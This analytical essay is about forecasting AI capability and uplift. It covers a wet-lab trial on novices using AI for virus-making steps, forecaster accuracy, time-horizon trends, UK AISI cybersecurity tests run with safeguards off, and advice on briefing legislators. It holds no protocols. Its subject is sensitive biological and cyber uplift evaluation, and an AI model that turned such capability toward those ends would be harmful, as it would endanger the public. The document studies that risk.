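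| | Internet only | With AI | AI rate divided by internet-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated the novices. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI, and thought AI would raise that rate by only a third. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between the other two groups'. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is more useful here than knowledge of virology.

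A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 people in the AI group, but there were four, so the trial clearly contradicts that forecast. Whether the forecasters also overestimated the relative effect of AI is less clear, because the two groups had only nine successes in total, which makes the actual ratio in the last column very uncertain.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median forecast was that if researchers repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that is about five people in 2026 and eight in 2030, compared with four in 2025.

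These forecasts may be too cautious. A rise from 7% to 11% in four years is growth of about 12% a year, while time horizons on software tasks double several times a year. The forecasters also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most. But laboratory success need not rise at the same rate as time horizons, and the forecasters had data from only one trial.

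The forecasters expected danger to rise more slowly than laboratory success. They gave a median probability of 0.3% that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the perceived risk. The real result lowered the median to 0.2%, although 30 of the 65 forecasters left their estimates unchanged and nine raised them.

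### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasters made the opposite error in a tournament the same institute held in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions of 169 superforecasters and subject experts with what happened by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities these forecasters had given to the AI results that occurred. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

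| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters expected the least from AI in both surveys, which made their forecasts more accurate for the wet-lab trial but less accurate here. Their better result in the wet-lab survey may therefore partly reflect a general habit of expecting little change.

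The tournament's participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, but they captured 0.01 million. The subject experts were even more optimistic about both.

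A simple formula that continued the current trend did better than individual forecasters across the 38 questions with known answers. This only modestly supports extrapolating AI trends, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

People who follow AI closely have forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

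| Benchmark | Type of task | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | Machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

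Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI read some forecasters' reasons and concluded that their Cybench forecasts were off partly because they did not extrapolate the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters expected scores to climb quickly to the practical maximum of about 90%.

The same people gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. The higher rating is compatible with the wet-lab result, because a company's rating is a judgement about what its models could enable and can rise even when a trial finds no significant uplift.

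Neither kind of error is enough to show exponential growth bias. The wet-lab forecasts concerned one result on one date, so there was no growth to miscalculate. Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long, and someone may forecast too low a score because they expect progress to slow. A proper test would give forecasters the growth rate, as Schonger and Sele did.

The survey's revenue question comes closer to a test, because revenue has no fixed ceiling. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion, and many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. The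 forecasters therefore seem to have multiplied correctly but started too low and assumed too little growth.

Experts can also disagree widely about how soon AI will reach a milestone. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger cite two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since largely supported Cowen's prediction, at least on the institute's own test.

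### Why uplift can lag behind ability

Even a correct forecast of a model's ability would not be a forecast of uplift. Many tasks consist of steps that must all succeed, and the weakest step can hold back the whole task. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later p is the chance of completing a step after getting that far, the chance of finishing is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of making a good plan, a 50% chance of preparing the materials correctly and a 10% chance of completing a delicate manual step. The novice's chance of finishing is then 2.5%. An AI model that guaranteed success at the first two steps would raise that to 10%, but no model could raise it further without also helping with the manual step.

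A similar limit applies to saving time. If AI makes a fraction f of a job k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

When AI does 60% of a job ten times faster, the whole job is about 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60% took no time, the whole job would be only 2.5 times faster. In research, judgement may be one of the parts that AI speeds up less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although models were still improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers.

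Reporting benchmark results as percentages can also distort the trend, because scores flatten near 100% even if the underlying improvement is steady. Suppose the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for every wrong one, double with each new model. A score that starts at 1% would reach 14% after four new models, 72% after eight, and 98% after twelve. Someone who saw only the rise from 14% to 72% would expect too much of the next models, and someone who saw only the last few scores might think progress had stopped.

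When models max out a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, but drawing one trend line through the results of both assumes that they measure the same ability on the same scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a set of cybersecurity tasks in which only six would take a human expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer use the set to measure how long a task the model could manage.

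Doubling times change too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two later models did better than either trend predicted. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold with a doubling time of 8 months and 34-fold with one of 4.7 months. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and it found that allowing models more computing power during tests changes how fast they appear to improve.

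It is equally hard to say how much AI is speeding up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

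### When a pass-or-fail result hides progress

A measure that counts only complete successes can stay at zero while ability rises. The table shows a ten-step task in which a model has the same chance of completing each step.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten | Average successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.3 |
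| 90% | 35% | 4.2 |
| 95% | 60% | 7.2 |
| 99% | 90% | 10.9 |

A model that improves from 50% to 70% on each step of a multi-step task has become much more capable, but 12 attempts at the whole task would probably produce no successes before or after the improvement. An improvement from 80% to 95% per step raises the average from about one success to seven. Random variation also makes a score of zero harder to interpret. A model that fails all 12 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%, using a 95% confidence limit.

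AISI saw an abrupt change of this kind with its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, before a technical fault stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

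The success rate jumped from 0% to 100%, but the underlying ability may have risen more gradually. A zero doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol almost succeeded or made no progress. On an easier network, where AISI counted 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 but never finished, so on a pass-or-fail test it would have scored zero, the same as a model that completed no steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

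The main outcome of the wet-lab trial was also pass-or-fail, since participants had to complete all three core tasks. The AI group's lead on most intermediate steps might therefore be an early sign of uplift that the main outcome missed. But partial progress doesn't guarantee that success is near. If one step is much harder than the others, several generations of models could help novices reach that step without helping any of them complete it.

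### How long does an uplift finding stay current?

METR's trial with software developers is a useful test because METR tried to repeat it within months. AI slowed down the developers in the original trial, but afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, as Willison reports.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. As before, each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use.

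| Trial | Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results point to a speedup, but both confidence intervals include zero. The results probably understate the benefit of AI, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from joining.

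*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this explanation. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had the most reason to keep those tasks out of the trial.

By February 2026, METR thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025, but it could not say how much more. Within about a year, the 19% slowdown had become a doubtful estimate of the effect of current tools. The tools' popularity also made the figure harder to update, because it is hard to recruit a control group when people won't work without AI.

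Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's own impressions. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Their forecast was lower than if the previous year's growth had continued, whether linearly (2.7) or exponentially (3.1), perhaps because they expected the gains to level off. METR has reasons to doubt the size of the estimates, and its own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been, gave the lowest ones.

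METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that compared two AI models. People had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. On this task, a measurement made with the older model would have been out of date as soon as people switched to the newer one. The pilot doesn't show how much either model helped compared with no AI.

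Laboratory trials are even harder to keep current. The wet-lab trial took four people more than a year of work, and companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks it ran. One of its organisers, in a post for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmark results that companies collect for each new model. He also warns that researchers don't yet know whether the trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI can help people outside them.

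## How can a briefing report a steep trend beside a small measured effect?

Suppose a legislator asks in December 2026 whether AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Her adviser has two main pieces of evidence. The wet-lab trial of summer 2025 found no significant benefit for novices, while time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Both findings are accurate, but either can mislead on its own.

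To decide how to present a steep trend beside a small measured effect, the adviser has to draw on experiments about epidemics, savings, graphs and climate. Most participants were students or online volunteers. None of the experiments tested how legislators read evidence about AI, so the advice is an inference from other fields.

### Two poor briefings

The adviser could report only the null result:

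> A randomised trial with 153 people found that AI gives novices no significant help with the laboratory steps of making a virus. The evidence does not support fears that AI will enable untrained people to do such work.

Without a date, the first sentence turns a result about mid-2025 models into a claim about AI in general. "No significant help" also sounds like "hardly any help", although the data were compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by 2.6. The second sentence treats that uncertain level as a forecast. Hong and colleagues were more careful, writing that "mid-2025" models did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit, and warning against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk.

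The adviser could instead report only the steep curve:

> AI is improving exponentially. The length of tasks it can do has risen from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months and is now doubling every 3.6 months. By the end of 2027, AI will be able to work alone for nearly seven weeks, and novices will be able to use it to make a virus.

This version presents task difficulty as the time a model can work alone, omits the 50% success rate, and states a projection as fact. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review said people often misread the original time-horizon chart because its measures are complicated.

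No trend supports the claim about viruses. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work, writing for METR (2026), points out that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by sight than for software tasks. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. A software trend is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do in a laboratory, let alone to what a novice can do with its help.

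### A better briefing

> Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps of making a virus. About half could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Four of those 77 people completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage from AI. It did not cover trained biologists, obtaining materials, carrying out the whole process as one project, or models released after August 2025. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, but researchers compared only the models' advice, not people's work in a laboratory. AI is improving fast on tests that consist mostly of software tasks. In November 2026, the best public models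 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, around September 2027, though measurement error could move that date by four months either way. If the length instead rises by the same number of hours each month, it will reach 167 hours around the end of 2029. Models do less well on everyday work than on these tests, and projections of task length do not show how much AI will help novices in a laboratory. Measuring that would take a new trial. If the best models manage less than 100 hours in November 2027, progress on these tasks will have slowed.

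Three familiar model names and the dates are probably enough for a legislator, and a footnote could list the other models. Participants also had OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.5, among others, and received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

### The arithmetic

The 27 hours come from Kinniment and colleagues. If t is the number of months after November 2026 and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the time horizon in hours will be

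h(t) = 27 × 2^(t/3.6)

A year contains 3.33 doublings, which multiply 27 by about ten. For the constant gain, the adviser assumes that the horizon doubled from 13.5 to 27 hours over the latest 3.6 months and will keep rising by 13.5 hours in each such period:

h(t) = 27 + 13.5 × (t/3.6)

| Months after November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Adding 13.5 hours every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
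| 3.6 | 54 hours | 40.5 hours |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 54 hours |
| 10.8 | 216 hours | 67.5 hours |
| 12 | about 270 hours | 72 hours |

To find when the horizon would reach a threshold of M hours, one solves the first formula for t:

t = 3.6 × log₂(M/27)

For 167 hours, this gives 2.63 doublings, or 9.5 months. METR has used the same figure for a month of work.

The constant gain is less likely than exponential growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. The constant gain is still useful because it shows the legislator how much of the projection depends on compounding. It is also roughly what she might assume if she ignored compounding.

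The September 2027 estimate is uncertain. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3 either way, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would put the 167-hour mark anywhere from 5 to 14 months away. Accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% and bring the date forward by one to two months. If the horizon doubled only every 6 to 7 months, the long-run pace in METR's original paper, reaching 167 hours would take 16 to 18 months.

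The test for a slowdown also has to allow for these errors. METR's author writes that the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. After six months, the doubling series would reach 86 hours and the constant-gain series about 50, too close for a single measurement to separate reliably. After a year, they would reach 270 and 72 hours. A result below 100 hours at that point would mean a doubling time of more than six months, and a factor-of-two error would not be enough to explain the shortfall from 270.

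METR would also need enough long tasks, or the results could level off only because the test had reached its limit.

### The experiments behind the changes

The better briefing gives a doubling time and a date. In Schonger and Sele's Swiss experiment, fewer students underestimated growth when they worked with doubling times, or when they estimated time instead of case numbers. The adviser does the calculation because Levy and Tasoff found that people often don't realise they need help with it. However, the Swiss experiment did not test dates that someone else had calculated.

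The same experiment gives some support for showing two projections, since students judged the benefit of slowing an outbreak more consistently after estimating both the fast and the slow growth. The projections need the word "if" because growth can slow, as it did in the United States in 2020 before the date that Jäckle and Ettensperger's students had to forecast.

The briefing uses words and numbers rather than a graph because many people misread amounts on a logarithmic scale, and people often forecast too little growth from a linear one. It also avoids announcing a "breakthrough", since Liu and colleagues found that a yes-or-no chart made most people see a sudden break in a gradual change.

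Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, so the briefing gives dates and model names. The counts "four of 77" and "five of 76" show how few successes there were. None of the communication experiments tested whether readers interpret such counts better than the phrase "no significant difference".

An adviser who mentions earlier forecasts should explain why they changed. METR's original paper predicted that models would reach the one-month threshold in 2030, and the new projection is 2027. Because of the trend effect, a legislator who sees both dates may expect the next one to be earlier still. The date became earlier because the doubling time shortened from 6 or 7 months to 3.6, and it could become later if the doubling time lengthened.

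### How official texts present the evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes its purpose as cutting through hype and misinformation about what leading systems "can and cannot currently do".

The institute presents some trends clearly. For example, it reports that models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025, so a reader can see the level on both dates and how much it rose.

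The institute also warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast", but it gives a doubling time of about eight months for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. A legislator will probably want to know what that means for next year. If her adviser doesn't do the calculation, she may do it in her head and get too low a number. The adviser could tell her what the length would be if the trend continued, without claiming that it will.

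The institute calls the eight-month doubling time "an estimated upper bound". An upper bound on the doubling time is a lower bound on the speed of growth, but some readers may think eight months is the fastest plausible pace. "Doubling at least every eight months" would have been clearer.

The biology results are harder to summarise accurately. The institute found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported these odds as "almost five times more likely".

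Odds compare successes with failures, so the two statements differ unless success is rare. If 5% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 20% in the AI group, or four times as many. If 50% had, it would mean about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. An adviser should give the success rate in each group if it is available.

Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory. The institute used a laboratory to check that selected AI-generated protocols could work. The 4.7 figure describes how well people wrote protocols, not whether they could carry them out.

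The institute does say that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). This doesn't show uplift without the success rate of people who had no AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the control group grew cells without AI.

The institute adds that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no significant link of this kind in the cell-growing task. Even where a link exists, it may arise because more motivated people both use AI more and work harder in the laboratory.

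The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the scientific evidence by independent experts. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The think tank BISI writes in its summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that AI developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

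"Could not rule out" is compatible with the wet-lab trial's null result, although a hurried reader might see a contradiction. An adviser can prevent this misreading by giving the upper limit, which shows how large a benefit remains possible. For the trial's main outcome, it was 2.6.

The word "trend" can also cause confusion. Active Site, which ran the trial in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reported no significant advantage on its most demanding measure but "a positive trend", meaning that the AI group did better on most of the steps. A legislator who read that phrase beside a doubling time could easily think that uplift was rising, which a single trial cannot show. Writing "The AI group did better on most steps, but chance could explain the difference" avoids the problem.

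Old results can also reappear without their dates. On 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning alongside the UK institute's findings that models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to design plasmids (rings of DNA) from start to finish. The institute had published both findings in December 2025, ten months before the speech, so a statement that models "still" struggled needed a date or a newer test.

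### More trials, and safeguards before the results

A briefing that ends with "we need more data" gives the legislator little to act on. Luca Righetti, one of the organisers of the wet-lab trial, is more specific in his post for METR. He proposes that researchers run in-depth trials about twice a year and that AI companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost about $3.8 million. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Once a trial has recruited its participants, adding another model is fairly easy.

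Two trials a year would be enough to measure a trend in uplift if they used the same tasks and similar participants. Their size would limit what they could detect. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, which would mean going from the control group's 6.6% success rate to about 22% with AI. A trial the size of the first would probably detect that difference, but it could easily miss a rise to 12%.

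Even frequent trials would give late warnings. Suppose a new model that provides substantial uplift comes out just after a trial has started with older models. The next trial starts six months later and runs for two months. If analysis and publication take another six months, as they did for the 2025 trial, the result appears 14 months after the model came out. If companies start building safeguards only then, and this takes six months, the safeguards are ready 20 months after the model came out.

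This is a reason to prepare safeguards early. Righetti distinguishes between when companies should start developing them and when they must work reliably. The filters that block dangerous chemical and biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. Using safeguards early would also let companies find and reduce false alarms, in which a model refuses legitimate scientific questions.

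Righetti accepts that companies can sometimes release a model before a trial is complete. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards later, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The company can't rely on later safeguards for a model that anyone can download, because it can't recall the copies.

If companies act early, their safeguards may prove unnecessary. They can limit this downside by building and testing the safeguards without applying the strictest settings to every user. They would also need to decide in advance which trial results would trigger stricter settings.

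In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded with AI and 1.3% if half did. These estimates are opinions, but they could give officials a starting point for choosing a trigger before they know the result and have a reason to argue about it.

### Objections to reporting the trend

Some people will object that reporting a steep trend is a form of advocacy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people in the AI industry reposting METR's chart "to death", often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. In the COVID-19 experiments, working through a series of doublings slightly increased support for restrictions.

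Extrapolations can also be badly wrong. Naam compared the task lengths implied by *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 and 114 times as long as the measured ones.

Leaving out the trend would influence the legislator too, because she might assume the 2025 result will still hold next year. It is fairer to choose the format in advance and keep it when the findings change. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, the adviser would report that the one-month threshold was now 21 months away instead of 9.5, and would give this the same prominence as the earlier estimate. The adviser can also keep evidence and recommendations in separate documents.

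Choosing a measure fairly is harder. An adviser who reports time horizons has picked a steep curve, and other measures may rise more slowly. The sentence about everyday work in the better briefing partly corrects for this. If internal company data continue to show slower progress, it will be worth reporting a separate doubling time for them.

Another objection is that milestones make AI seem more capable than it is. One of the UK AI Security Institute's key milestones is that models "started completing expert-level tasks" in cybersecurity in 2025. This meant that, for the first time, a model could complete any such task. The best models still failed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. A legislator who read only the milestone could think that AI had become as reliable as an expert.

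The same criticism applies to the 167-hour threshold in the better briefing. A model that reached it would still fail about half of tasks that long, and nothing would suddenly change that day. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A METR author therefore warns against drawing conclusions from month-long horizons.

A milestone still helps a legislator plan, because it turns a growth rate into a date. The adviser can make it less misleading by giving the current value, success rate and pace beside it, as the better briefing does. For uplift, the adviser shouldn't give a date until there are comparable trials from several dates.

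The last objection is that failed warnings reduce trust. If the horizon is only 90 hours in November 2027, the legislator may remember that her adviser predicted 167 hours by September but forget that the prediction was conditional. In Burgeno and Joslyn's snow experiment, being wrong usually reduced trust more than changing the forecast did, which suggests that advisers should at least not hide revisions. But the participants were students who saw forecasts made a day or two ahead, so the results may not apply to a politician who hears one warning a year.

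An adviser can reduce the damage by stating in advance what would count as a slowdown, then reporting the outcome, whatever it is. Parry and colleagues' survey shows that a wrong forecast can still be useful, because the forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together once they had seen the wet-lab result and one another's forecasts.

An adviser who reassured people in 2026 that the evidence did not support fears about AI would also lose trust if a later trial found a large uplift.
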